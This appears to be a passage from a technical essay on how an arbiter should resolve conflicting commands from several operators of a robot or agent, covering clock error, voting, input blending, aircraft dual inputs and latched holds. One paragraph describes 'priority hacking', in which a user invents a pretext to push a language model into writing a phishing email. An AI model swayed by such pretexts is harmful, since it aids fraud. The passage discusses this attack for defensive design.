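ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

With ε at 100 milliseconds and μ at 200, the warehouse clocks pass easily. They can put two commands in the wrong order only if neither operator was responding to the other. A monitoring program that reacts to other operators' commands in 5 milliseconds would need clocks with an ε about twenty times smaller.

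Going by arrival order is less reliable, because it can swap two commands when one led to the other. Lamport describes a process that sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process. The second process then sends its own request, which reaches the scheduler first. In the warehouse, Ana might use a weak radio link to order the robot to back up, then notice someone behind it and shout to Ben, who orders a halt over a good link. If Ben's halt arrives first, the robot treats Ana's earlier command as the latest and backs into the person behind it.

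### Last-writer-wins registers

Software often deals with late messages by using a *last-writer-wins register*, a memory cell that stores a value and its timestamp. A new value replaces the old one only if its timestamp is higher. *A comprehensive study of CRDTs* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) explains that two copies of the register therefore end up with the same value even if they receive the same commands in different orders.

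The register protects the robot against stale retransmissions. Suppose Chi orders the robot to continue at 09:00:00, but its confirmation gets lost. Ben orders a halt at 09:00:03, and at 09:00:05 Chi's console automatically resends the unconfirmed command. A robot that obeys whichever command arrived last starts moving again, although Chi has made no new decision. A robot with the register ignores the copy because it has an older timestamp than Ben's halt. The protection fails if the console gives the copy a new timestamp.

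ROS source code has a similar safeguard for cancellations. If a goal arrives with a timestamp at or before that of the last cancellation, the code treats the goal as already cancelled. The check misses goals with no timestamp, as well as old goals from a device whose clock is fast enough to make them look newer than the cancellation.

Large clock errors are much worse. If Chi's console is ten minutes fast, a "continue" sent at 09:00 carries the timestamp 09:10, and the register rejects every halt Ben sends for the next ten minutes. An attacker could block halts deliberately by dating a command to next year. An arbiter should therefore refuse timestamps further in the future than normal clock error would produce, and should never discard a halt just because its timestamp looks old.

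The register also hides disagreements. It keeps one command and drops the other without recording whether the later sender knew about the earlier command. *A comprehensive study of CRDTs* explains that a single timestamp isn't enough to detect that two updates were concurrent. It describes an alternative, the *multi-value register*, which keeps both. Each update carries a *version vector*, a list with one counter for each sender.

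Suppose the counters in each command show how many commands the sender has seen from Ana, Ben and Chi, in that order, including the new one. Ben's halt carries (0, 1, 0). If Chi hasn't seen it, Chi's "continue" carries (0, 0, 1). Each list is higher than the other in one position, so the commands are concurrent and the register keeps both. If Chi has seen the halt, Chi's command carries (0, 1, 1) and replaces Ben's. The arbiter can now tell a deliberate reversal from an accidental one, but it needs another rule to choose between concurrent commands.

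### Operators who keep reversing each other

Under the recency rule, the last operator to speak prevails, so operators who disagree have a reason to keep repeating their commands. Suppose a robot is standing still and both accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Chi orders it to continue, Ben orders it to halt one second later, and they keep alternating every second. In each two-second cycle the robot speeds up to 1 metre per second and slows to a standstill, covering one metre. After a minute it has travelled 30 metres, although Ben has ordered it to halt 30 times.

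Airbus airliners with sidesticks apply the recency rule to the two pilots. Each pilot has a button that takes priority from the other stick, and if both press it, the later press counts. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 had already stalled and was falling towards the Atlantic when the pilot in the left seat took priority. The pilot in the right seat took it back almost immediately without announcing it. The aircraft crashed less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. The exchange did not start the accident, but even two trained pilots sitting side by side overrode each other within moments.

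A limit on reversals would keep operators from repeatedly overriding each other, which accurate timestamps don't prevent because each new command is still the latest. For example, after two reversals in ten seconds, the agent could go to its safe state and stay there until the operators agree. This favours whoever wanted the stop, but stopping unnecessarily is usually less harmful than continuing when the agent should have stopped.

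### Why no arbiter can always decide in time

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can always determine within a fixed time which of two signals came first if the signals can arrive arbitrarily close together. The principle is named after an old puzzle about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either.

Suppose Ben's and Chi's signals enter a circuit that should produce 0 volts if Ben's came first and 5 volts if Chi's did. The argument then takes three steps:

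1. A physical device responds continuously. A tiny change in the gap between the signals makes only a tiny change in the voltage at any given moment.
2. If Ben's signal is well ahead, the output at the deadline is 0 volts. If Chi's is well ahead, it is 5.
3. As the gap varies from one case to the other, the output at the deadline must pass through every voltage in between. Some gaps therefore leave the circuit near 2.5 volts when time runs out.

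One part of the computer may read 2.5 volts as a 0 and another as a 1, so the brakes could follow Ben's command while the motor follows Chi's.

Lamport argues that stopping the robot whenever the circuit is undecided doesn't solve the problem, because the circuit must then decide whether it is undecided, and that decision also depends on a continuous input. Random noise doesn't solve it either. Noise makes it hard to balance the circuit at the midpoint on purpose, but it is as likely to push an output towards the midpoint as away from it.

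The argument depends on continuity, which no experiment of finite precision can prove. It also doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. If it falls tenfold with each nanosecond, waiting another ten nanoseconds makes a failure ten billion times less likely. A robot can easily wait that long. But Lamport thinks that before computer designers recognised the problem, some machines probably failed once or twice a week because of it.

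People take much longer to decide than circuits do, and Lamport suggests that a driver's indecision at a railway crossing could be fatal. A driver who approaches a tree in the middle of the road at full speed may also hesitate too long between left and right and hit it. Slowing down as the tree gets closer prevents the collision, though the driver may spend a while in front of the tree. Similarly, a robot that receives contradictory commands should start braking immediately, before it has worked out which came last. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Lamport shows that for two aircraft on a collision course, some starting positions must therefore lead to a collision, even though the pilots can also climb or dive.

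### Repairing the rule

*Sequence numbers* let the arbiter ignore duplicates and commands that arrive after a newer one from the same device. Each operator's device numbers its commands, and the arbiter accepts a command only if its number is higher than the last one it accepted from that device. The numbers can't be used to order commands from different operators, since Ben's seventh command may be newer than Chi's two-hundredth. If Ben's device restarts and begins again at 1, the arbiter will ignore his halts until the count passes the last number it accepted, so a device that restarts needs a new identifier.

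An *expiry time* makes the arbiter reject a command that has taken too long to arrive. It works across operators but depends on how closely the clocks agree. If an order to move expires 200 milliseconds after its timestamp and two clocks can differ by 100, the real limit is anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Ana's order to reverse took 120 milliseconds to arrive, so the robot might reject it as stale. The limit has to allow for the slowest normal connection, and halts should be exempt, because a late halt is usually still worth obeying.

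With a *collection window*, the arbiter waits briefly after the first command, then considers all the commands received so far together. In the timing example, a 50-millisecond window opens when Ben's halt arrives at 75 milliseconds and closes at 125 milliseconds, so it includes all three commands. A 40-millisecond window would miss Ana's command. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so it should brake while it waits.

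Any fixed window can miss a slow message. Lamport's 1978 algorithm avoids this by waiting until every other process has sent something with a later timestamp. But then one failed device stops the system from acting on any command. If Ben's tablet had a flat battery, for example, the agent couldn't act on Ana's command.

A *fixed tie-break* decides between commands that the arbiter can't put in order. Lamport allows any fixed order of the processes, but notes in a footnote that this gives some of them priority over others. In the timing example every pair of commands is tied, so the tie-break would settle the whole conflict by rank instead of recency.

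Applying a tie-break to one pair at a time can also produce a cycle. Suppose Chi had sent the command 30 milliseconds later, at 120, and the tie-break favoured Ana over Ben and Ben over Chi. Ana's and Ben's commands are 60 milliseconds apart, which counts as a tie, so Ana beats Ben. Ben's and Chi's are also 60 apart, so Ben beats Chi. But Chi's is 120 milliseconds after Ana's, more than clock error could account for, so Chi beats Ana, and no command beats both of the others. The arbiter should instead group all the commands in the collection window and apply a single rule to the group. The most-conservative-wins rule is a good choice because it doesn't depend on the order of the commands.

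The most useful fix is to require acknowledgement, so that a later operator must name the earlier command before overruling it. Lamport suggests something similar for a person who makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The system has no record of the call and may put the friend's request first. If the caller passes on the timestamp of the first request, the friend can ask for a later timestamp.

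In the warehouse, Chi's console would show Ben's halt and prompt Chi to confirm overruling it. A "continue" that doesn't name the halt would leave it in force. If Ana has also ordered a halt that Chi hasn't seen, Chi's "continue" can't cancel it. *A comprehensive study of CRDTs* describes a data structure with the same property, the *observed-remove set*, in which a removal deletes only the entries its sender had seen. A halt, by contrast, should cancel every earlier order to move, whether or not the halt's sender knew about it, as a cancellation does in ROS.

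Acknowledgement may take several seconds if Chi has to read and confirm a message, so it is unsuitable when the robot must move immediately to avoid harm. People may also click through a warning without reading it. Even an operator who has read about an earlier command can be wrong to overrule it. Chi may know that Ben halted the robot but not that Ana is pinned against the rack.

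## Combining the rules, counting votes and blending inputs

Each of the four rules picks the wrong operator in some situations, so a designer may want to combine them. The simplest way is to put them in a fixed order and use each one only when the rules before it leave a tie.

### A fixed order of criteria

One sensible order is restrictiveness, then rank, then nearness, then recency. The arbiter starts with every command in force and removes some at each step:

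1. Drop commands from anyone not entitled to give them, and commands that the same operator has since replaced.
2. Keep only the most restrictive commands. A halt scores 3, a pause 2, an override 1 and an order to continue 0.
3. If the remaining commands conflict, keep only those from the highest-ranked operators.
4. If they still conflict, keep only those from operators in the nearest zone. The zones are "beside the robot", "in sight of it" and "remote".
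5. If they still conflict, look for a command whose sender had seen all the others and chose to overrule them. If there is one, keep only that.
6. If they still conflict, go to the safe state and ask the operators to agree.

In the warehouse, Ben's halt is the only command left after step 2, so the robot goes to its safe state, which here means releasing Ana. If Ben says nothing, Ana's "reverse" beats Chi's "continue" at step 2.

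The later steps matter when two operators want different movements. Suppose Ben orders the robot to turn left and Dev, a supervisor of the same rank, orders it to turn right. Both commands are overrides, so both remain after steps 2 and 3. If Dev is beside the robot and Ben is 20 metres away, Dev's command is chosen at step 4 and the robot turns right.

When the arbiter applies the criteria in order, the first one usually decides the outcome. In the warehouse, restrictiveness, rank and nearness each favour a different operator, so the arbiter never gets past the first criterion. The later criteria only break ties, so a designer who puts rank first still gets all the failures of the rank rule.

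Very fine distinctions have a similar effect. If the arbiter compared distances in centimetres, two operators would almost never tie, so it would almost never reach step 5. Coarse zones leave some cases for the later steps, though an operator near a boundary can win or lose by taking one pace. The arbiter should at least fix everyone's zone when the conflict begins, so that its decision doesn't change as people walk about.

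### A mixture with no winner

A designer might find the fixed order too rigid and want nearness to outweigh a small difference in rank but not a large one. Under one such rule, rank decides when two operators' ranks differ by two or more, and nearness decides otherwise.

| Pair (rank) | Difference in rank | What decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1) and Ben (2) | 1 | Nearness | Ana |
| Ben (2) and Chi (3) | 1 | Nearness | Ben |
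| Chi (3) and Ana (1) | 2 | Rank | Chi |

Ana beats Ben, Ben beats Chi and Chi beats Ana, so nobody beats both of the others. Every pair has a clear winner, so the problem would not show up in tests with two operators.

The robot's behavior now depends on how the arbiter is coded. Suppose the arbiter compares two commands, keeps the winner and compares that with the third. If it starts with Ana and Ben, Ana wins and then loses to Chi. If it starts with Ben and Chi, Ben wins and then loses to Ana. If it starts with Chi and Ana, Chi wins and then loses to Ben. The last command compared always wins, so an arbiter that handles commands as they arrive would follow the recency rule, even if nobody intended it to. An arbiter that switched whenever another command beat the current one would never stop switching.

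This happens for the same reason as the cycle of nearly simultaneous commands. Ana ties with Ben on rank, and Ben ties with Chi, but Ana doesn't tie with Chi. Decision theorists call this kind of rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. The fixed order avoids the problem because each command has its own score at each step, so two commands that both tie with a third must also tie with each other.

Grouping the ranks into classes fixes the mixture, because the order of comparison no longer determines who wins. The designer has to decide where to divide the classes. If floor workers and supervisors form one class and fleet controllers a higher one, Chi wins. If supervisors and fleet controllers share the higher class, both outrank Ana, and Ben beats Chi by being nearer.

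Language models may have similar cycles in their priorities. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, represent a model's priorities as a graph, with an arrow from one instruction or value to another if the model chooses the first over the second. They point out that the arrows can form a cycle and can change with context. They argue from examples rather than measurements, and they discuss instructions and values, not operators. Still, the possibility of cycles is a reason not to ask a model to weigh rank, nearness and urgency for itself, since its choices between pairs may not form a consistent order.

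Tang and colleagues also describe *priority hacking*, in which an attacker invents a context that changes what the model favours. In their example, a user who wants a phishing email claims to be a journalist exposing the dumping of toxic waste. An operator who falsely claims to be standing beside the robot would be manipulating an arbiter in much the same way. Tang and colleagues propose checking such claims against outside sources. They regard a cycle as an irreconcilable paradox, but an arbiter often doesn't need to resolve one, because it can go to a safe state without working out who is right.

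### Voting on a halt

Process plants combine inputs differently, by counting votes. Their automatic shutdown systems, called *safety instrumented systems*, often have several sensors and shut the plant down when at least k of the n sensors report danger. With a two-of-three rule, one broken sensor can neither shut down a healthy plant nor prevent a necessary shutdown. An arbiter can count operators' halt commands in the same way. Letting any operator halt the robot is the case in which k is 1.

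Let d be the probability that an operator orders a halt when there is a real hazard, and f the probability that the operator orders one when there isn't. If the operators decide independently, the binomial distribution gives both error rates:

P(missed stop) = Σ C(n, i) × dⁱ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k − 1

P(needless stop) = Σ C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i operators from n. The first sum covers cases where too few operators react to a real hazard, and the second covers cases where enough operators react when there is no hazard.

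Suppose there are three operators, d is 0.9 and f is 0.02. Under the two-of-three rule, the arbiter misses a hazard if no operator orders a halt (0.1³ = 0.001) or only one does (3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027), so the probability of a miss is 0.028. It stops needlessly if exactly two operators order a halt by mistake (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 = 0.001176) or all three do (0.02³ = 0.000008), so the probability of a needless stop is about 0.0012.

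| Rule | Missed stops, when there is a hazard | Needless stops, when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| One operator alone | 10% | 2% |
| One of three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Three of three | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

Under the two-of-three rule, the agent misses fewer hazards and makes fewer needless stops than it does with a single operator. Under the one-of-three rule, it misses even fewer hazards but makes about 50 times as many needless stops as under two-of-three.

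To choose between them, let q be the probability of a hazard on a given occasion, and let M and N again be the costs of a missed stop and a needless one. The two rules differ only when exactly one operator orders a halt. Ignoring that halt costs q × 0.027 × M on average. Obeying it costs (1 − q) × 0.0576 × N, because 3 × 0.02 × 0.98² is about 0.0576. One-of-three is therefore the cheaper rule when

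M / N > 2.13 × (1 − q) / q.

The last fraction is the odds against a hazard. If there is a hazard on one occasion in 100, the odds are 99 to 1, and one-of-three is better if a missed stop is more than about 211 times as harmful as a needless one. If there is a hazard on one occasion in 1,000, a missed stop has to be more than about 2,130 times as harmful. At the ratio of 1,000 used earlier to defend obeying every halt, one-of-three is therefore better in the first case but not in the second.

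The figure of 2.13 measures how much the other operators' silence counts against a lone halt. In a real hazard, at least one of them would probably have spoken too, provided they could see it. Chi can't see Ana, so Chi's silence is no evidence that Ana is safe, and an arbiter that waits for Chi's vote makes the robot needlessly hard to stop. The arbiter should count only operators who can see what might go wrong.

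The results also depend on what counts as an "occasion". If the three operators judged the robot afresh every minute with these error rates, the one-of-three rule would cause about 3.5 needless stops an hour, which nobody would tolerate, while the two-of-three rule would cause one every 14 hours. Designers therefore need to measure false alarms and hazards over the same period before they use the formula.

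Waiting for a second vote also takes time. Suppose three operators each send a halt, and each operator's reaction time is equally likely to be anything between zero and two seconds. On average, the first halt arrives after half a second and the second after one second. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 75 centimetres in that extra half second. It would be safer to brake on the first halt and use the vote only to decide whether the robot may restart.

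A two-of-three vote makes a stolen account less disruptive, because the thief can't halt the robot alone. But the thief can still do harm by staying silent, because both remaining operators then have to react to stop the robot. This raises the chance of a missed stop from 2.8 to 19 per cent. Under a one-of-three rule, it rises only to 1 per cent.

### Voting on more than two options

Some designers let people vote on where a robot should go. Salisbury (2014) describes *crowd robotics*, in which many people connected to one system steer a robot together. The software filters out unreliable users, combines the rest of the input in real time, moves the robot in the direction with the most agreement and sends the crowd new footage. The crowd replaces the pilot, and the system still uses people's understanding of the scene.

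With three operators, though, a vote on more than two options can easily produce no winner. In the warehouse, a simple count gives one vote each to reversing, halting and continuing. Asking for second choices may not help:

| Operator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reverse | Halt | Continue |
| Ben | Halt | Continue | Reverse |
| Chi | Continue | Reverse | Halt |

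Ben might put reversing last because he fears that someone is behind the robot. Ana and Chi prefer reversing to halting, Ana and Ben prefer halting to continuing, and Ben and Chi prefer continuing to reversing. The majority preferences form the same kind of cycle as before, even though each operator's own preferences are consistent. This is known as Condorcet's paradox.

The arbiter should ask the operators whether to end the current action. A yes-or-no question can't produce a cycle, because it has only two options. Ana and Ben both want the robot to stop pushing, so the push ends by two votes to one. Nobody has to vote on what comes next while Ana is still trapped.

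### When everyone fails together

The calculation assumed that operators fail independently. That assumption can fail badly, as it did in the death at Davis station in February 2026, where riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have stopped the escalator with one press of a button, so it followed a one-of-n rule with a large n. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before someone called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

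If 12 people each had an independent 90 per cent chance of pressing the button, the chance that none would press it would be one in a trillion. For that chance to reach even 5 per cent, each person's probability of pressing would have to fall to about 22 per cent. So either the riders were individually very unlikely to press the button, or something made them fail together. We can't tell from the video which explanation is right, but Perez notes a detail that suggests a shared cause. Two riders briefly pulled at the man before moving on, so they were willing to help, yet neither used the button. They may not have known about it, or may not have thought they were allowed to use it, in which case more riders with the same gap in their knowledge would not have helped much.

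The transit authority seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In a statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, it told the public that anyone can stop an escalator with the red "STOP" button at the top or bottom. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that in the July accident on the same escalator, the person just ahead of the trapped rider pressed the button. Axios' *Another Davis escalator incident* (2026) reported that the rider went to hospital, and WHDH describes a hand injury. One press was enough to stop the escalator, which would have kept running under a two-of-three rule until a second person pressed a button.

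The February accident became news because everybody failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often bystanders fail. Perez also cites a study of CCTV footage from several countries that found at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight is rather different from an escalator accident, but the finding is a reason not to treat Davis station as typical.

Even a modest shared cause of failure changes the figures for three operators. Suppose each operator still has a 10 per cent chance of missing a hazard, but half of that chance comes from something that silences all three at once, such as a frozen camera feed. The chance of a missed stop rises from 0.1 to 5.0 per cent under one-of-three, and from 2.8 to 5.8 per cent under two-of-three. The two rules now miss almost the same number of hazards because most misses happen when all three operators are silent. If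 false alarms are still independent, the multiplier in the cost formula rises from 2.13 to about 7.7, which also weakens the case for one-of-three.

A fourth operator watching the same frozen picture would add nothing, but a pressure sensor in the robot's bumper would help a lot, because it works without the camera and, unlike an operator, won't wait for somebody else to press the button. Plant engineers combine different types of sensor for the same reason.

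### Blending two inputs

Instead of choosing one command, an arbiter can mix them. For two inputs u₁ and u₂, the usual formula is

u = α × u₁ + (1 − α) × u₂,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first input's share. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses it to mix an operator's joypad commands with the robot's own commands for avoiding obstacles. The paper sets α at 0.5, a value chosen by rule of thumb, so that both inputs count equally.

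The same idea works with two people. In *dual-user teleoperation*, two users control one distant robot, often as trainer and trainee. *Dual-User Teleoperation Systems* (Khademian and Hashtrudi-Zaad, 2012) proposes a controller with a *dominance factor* that adjusts each user's authority over the robot. As a simple illustration, the trainer might have a share of 0.7 and the trainee 0.3. If the trainer moves an instrument 10 millimetres to the right and the trainee moves it 14, the robot moves it 11.2. The trainer can start with a large share and reduce it as the trainee improves.

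Setting the share to 0 or 1 leaves one of the two users with no information from the robot's side, according to *Enhanced transparency dual-user shared control teleoperation architecture with multiple adaptive dominance factors*. A trainer in that position would lose the feel of the robot while still being responsible for stepping in. The paper instead uses several adjustable factors, which let a supervisor and an operator switch roles freely.

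Blending works for the trainer and trainee because they agree on the direction and differ only about the distance. If 10 and 14 millimetres are both acceptable, so is everything in between. A set is *convex* if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. When the set of safe actions isn't convex, the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one operator steers 30 degrees left around a pillar and another steers 30 degrees right, an equal blend drives the robot into the pillar.

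Blending also fails for halts. Suppose Ben orders the robot to halt (a speed of zero) and Chi wants it to continue at 1.5 metres per second. An equal blend keeps it moving at 0.75. Even if Ben's share is 90 per cent, the robot still moves forward at 0.15 metres per second. If Ana orders it to reverse at 0.5 metres per second while Chi orders it forward at 1.0, an equal blend drives it into her at 0.25. Blending is even less useful for the migration, since an agent can't half delete a record.

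### Two pilots on two sticks

Airbus airliners blend two pilots' inputs. Their two sidesticks have no mechanical connection, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. ATSB's *Control issues during landing and go-around involving Airbus A321, VH-OYF, Sydney Airport* (2026), by Australia's transport safety investigator, quotes the airline's manual on what happens when both pilots move their sticks. The aircraft adds the two inputs together, up to the equivalent of one stick's full deflection. Lights come on and a voice announces "dual input". The recency rule described earlier applies only once a pilot presses the priority button.

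Adding differs from averaging when the pilots agree. The Boeing 777 has linked controls, but a strong opposing force can temporarily separate them. Its computers then use the average of the two positions, according to *Dual inputs*, an article by the French air accident investigator BEA. The table compares adding and averaging. Inputs are percentages of full deflection, and positive numbers mean nose up.

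| First pilot | Second pilot | Sum, limited to 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +30 | +60 | +30 |
| +80 | +60 | +100 | +70 |
| +80 | −30 | +50 | +25 |
| +50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |

Neither method preserves the disagreement. In the last row, the result is the same as if both pilots had let go, which is why the spoken warning is important.

The ATSB describes a landing at Sydney on 26 June 2025 in which a Jetstar A321 with 234 passengers floated along the runway and drifted left. Just before touchdown, the captain ordered the first officer to abandon the landing. As the first officer pulled the nose up, the captain instinctively moved the other stick, and both pilots gave inputs for six seconds. The captain noticed only when the warning sounded, then pressed the button and announced the change of control. The handover interrupted the crew's routine and they retracted a stage of flap out of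 sequence, but the aircraft landed safely on its next approach.

The two pilots had the same goal, but adding their inputs could still have caused trouble. Two moderate pulls can add up to one large pull, and the captain's main worry was that the nose would rise too fast and the tail would strike the runway. That didn't happen, but when operators can't feel each other's inputs and the system adds them, operators who agree can together command more than either intended.

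Opposed inputs have done more damage, as in a hard landing at London Luton in February 2012. The pilot flying an A319 pushed the nose down as the crew began to abandon the landing. The commander pulled up, but this did not override the other pilot's input, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's report on the British investigation. The impact destroyed the landing gear, though nobody was hurt. When a system adds the pilots' inputs together, a commander has to offset the other pilot's input before the aircraft responds as intended, and may not know how large that input is.

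Linked controls don't remove the problem. BEA describes an ATR 72 that was descending towards Sydney in February 2014 when its speed rose suddenly. The captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot, who then pushed the opposite way. The force separated the two columns, which on this aircraft left each pilot controlling only the elevator on their own side. The loads exceeded the aircraft's structural limit, damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member. On a Boeing 777 approaching Paris in 2022, the captain pushed the nose down while the co-pilot pulled it up, and they continued to make simultaneous inputs for 53 seconds before the crew recovered the flight path.

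Dual inputs are uncommon. Air France's monitoring found about one for every 2,500 flights on its 777s in 2022, and most recorded cases were brief interventions around take-off or landing. BEA also summarises an Airbus analysis that separates "comfort" inputs, which are small, brief adjustments to the flight path, from "instinctive" reactions to something unexpected. Comfort inputs generally have little effect on safety unless the other pilot is surprised and opposes them. Instinctive inputs are larger and last longer.

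An arbiter can blend the inputs of two trained operators making small adjustments to a robot's path, as long as each can see or feel what the other is doing. Once their inputs point in opposite directions, or differ by more than a limit the designer has tested, the arbiter should stop blending, warn both operators and apply the fixed order of criteria. It should never blend a halt with other inputs. In an aircraft, rather than share control, one pilot has to take it and say so aloud. The captain of the ATR didn't, and the aircraft had no dual-input warning.

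## Keeping an agent stopped and deciding who may restart it

Choosing which command wins does little good if any operator can restart the agent a second later. Suppose Ben's halt wins, and the robot backs away from Ana and stops. Chi, who sees only a late delivery, then presses "start" while Ana is reaching under the robot for her scanner. To prevent this, a halt has to create a *hold*, a stop that stays in force until someone deliberately releases it.

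### Stop, release and restart

ISO's emergency-stop standard and section 1.2.4.3 of the European Union's machinery regulation both separate releasing a stop from restarting the machine. Together they give this sequence:

1. Someone presses the button. It latches, so the stop command continues after they let go.
2. While the button is latched, start commands have no effect.
3. Someone releases the button deliberately, for instance by twisting it.
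4. The machine stays still, because the release only permits a restart.
5. Someone gives a new start command.

If Chi presses "start" during step 2, the arbiter should discard the command. If it saved the command, the release in step 3 would start the robot, much as relinquishing a command in BACnet can put an older one back into effect. The hold should also stay in place through a power cut, since the regulation forbids a machine from starting unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns.

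The regulation makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart without anyone's intervention if this doesn't create a hazard. The exception could reasonably cover a robot that has paused for a passing pedestrian, but not one that has just pinned someone.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies the same sequence to a humanoid. The robot's safe state is standing in balance, because it would collapse without power. After any stop, the safety logic stays latched until the operator clears the cause and acknowledges the stop on a control panel.

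The safety-equipment maker Pilz says in *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* that ISO's standard allows a reset only at the device that triggered the stop, not from a central control room. Chi would have to send someone to the robot, and that person would probably notice Ana. But an ordinary button doesn't record who is relying on it. If Ana and Ben both press the same button, it still has only one latch, and Ben can release it while Ana is under the robot. In ISO's standard itself, an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

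### Finding out whether it is safe

Twisting a button shows only that someone wanted to release the stop; the danger may remain. OSHA's crane rules also require a judgement about safety. Under 29 CFR 1926.1418, a driver with a safety concern may refuse to handle loads until a qualified person has determined that safety is assured. Under section 1926.1419(g), a driver who needs to discuss a safety problem with the signaller must stop, and work resumes only when both agree it is resolved.

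J. J. Keller's *Summary and Explanation of the Rule, Subpart CC* (2026) reprints OSHA's reasoning on who counts as a qualified person. People can qualify through a degree, a certificate or long experience, but they must also have shown they can solve problems of the relevant kind, so seniority alone isn't enough. The qualified person must find either that there was no hazard or that corrective action has removed it.

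Two commenters wanted drivers to stop only for possible breaches of the crane rules. OSHA refused, partly because a driver who wasn't sure whether something was a breach might hesitate. It also argued that the decision to resume should depend on whether the lift is safe, not on whether the driver's concern fits a particular rule. Similarly, anyone thinking of releasing Ben's halt should find out whether Ana is clear of the robot before considering whether Ben was right to order it.

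The two crane rules give the driver different amounts of control over the restart. Under 1926.1419(g), the driver can keep the crane stopped by not agreeing. Under 1926.1418, the driver can no longer refuse once the qualified person has made a finding, unless the driver identifies another concern. One commenter feared that employers would pressure the qualified person to approve the lift. The committee that negotiated the rule shared this fear, but OSHA knew of no further measure that would help.

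### One lock for each person

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* gives stronger protection to people who service machines that could injure them by starting up. The basic method, *lockout*, is to put a lock on the switch or valve that cuts off the machine's energy. A push button doesn't qualify. When a group does the work, each worker attaches a personal lock to a shared device, such as a box containing the key to the main switch. Each lock shows who applied it, and normally only that person may remove it. The machine stays off until every lock has been removed.

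US railways use a similar rule for groups. According to FindLaw's *Blue signal display*, each craft or group must display a blue signal before its workers go on, under or between rail vehicles, and only that craft or group may remove it. A personal lock is safer, because a group could remove its signal while one member is still under a vehicle.

### The set of holds

An arbiter can reproduce personal locks in software. Let H be the set of operators who have a hold in force.

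- When operator *o* orders a halt, H becomes H ∪ {*o*}.
- When *o* releases the hold, H becomes H \ {*o*}, meaning H without *o*.
- The agent may work only when H is empty.

Moving to the safe state doesn't count as "work", so the robot can still back away from Ana during a hold. When the set of holds is empty, the robot is allowed to start but doesn't start automatically. The table shows what the warehouse operators do over an afternoon.

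| Time | What happens | Holds in force | May the robot work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Ana orders the robot to reverse, which includes a halt | Ana | No, but it backs away from her |
| 14:00:01 | Ben orders a halt | Ana, Ben | No |
| 14:00:03 | Chi orders it to continue | Ana, Ben | No |
| 14:04 | Ana steps clear and releases her hold | Ben | No |
| 14:30 | Ben goes home without releasing his | Ben | No |
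| 15:10 | Dev, the other supervisor, checks the aisle and releases Ben's hold | None | Yes, but it stays still |
| 15:11 | Chi orders it to start | None | Yes, and it drives off |

If the arbiter stored only a single "stopped" flag, Ana's release at 14:04 would also cancel Ben's halt. A counter that goes up with each halt and down with each release would fail if a message arrived twice. Ana's and Ben's halts bring the counter to two, so if Ana's device sends her release twice, the counter falls to zero while Ben's halt is still in force. A set avoids this problem because removing Ana twice has the same effect as removing her once.

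Boston Dynamics sells robots that use something close to this model. The company's *E-Stop Service* describes how one or more computers register with the robot as *endpoints* and must keep checking in. The robot allows power to its motors only if every endpoint has checked in on time and none is requesting a stop. Clearing a stop doesn't turn the motors on. A lost connection to any endpoint also blocks power, so it acts as a hold.

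The list of endpoints is a weak point because a program can send the robot a new configuration that erases every endpoint registered before. The robot cuts power immediately as a precaution when this happens, but if the new list leaves out Ben's tablet, the robot can start again without Ben's agreement. Anyone who can edit the list of operators can therefore release everyone's holds, so the arbiter should guard permission to edit the list as carefully as permission to release a hold. It could, for example, refuse to remove an operator who has a hold in force.

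### When an operator leaves without releasing a hold

From 14:30 to 15:10 the warehouse robot stands idle because Ben forgot to release his hold. This stop is needless, but ending his hold too early could let the robot run when it should stay stopped. Designers have three main remedies for forgotten holds.

| Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|
| The hold expires after a set time | A missed stop, if the danger lasts longer than the timer |
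| A superior releases it and writes down a reason | A missed stop, if the superior can't see the danger or is in a hurry |
| A second person must review the release | A longer needless stop, if nobody is available to review it |

Automatic expiry is the easiest remedy and the most dangerous, because it ends a hold without anyone checking. Suppose operators need their holds for 20 minutes on average, and the lengths follow an exponential distribution. The chance that an operator still needs a hold after an hour is then e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. In a warehouse with ten holds a day, a one-hour timer would release a hold that someone still needed about every other day. When a hold protects against a physical hazard, the timer should send a reminder instead of releasing the hold.

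Letting permission to run expire is much safer than letting a stop order expire. On Boston Dynamics' robots, an endpoint's approval lapses unless the endpoint keeps checking in, so the robot stops if the operator disappears.

A superior who must give a written reason can be held to account later, but the written reason doesn't remove the hazard. A reviewer can catch some of the superior's mistakes. If the superior wrongly approves 5 per cent of releases and the reviewer catches four-fifths of those, 1 per cent get through. But if half of the mistakes come from a camera feed that misleads both people, the figure rises to 3 per cent. The reviewer should therefore check the hazard by a different method from the superior's, preferably in person.

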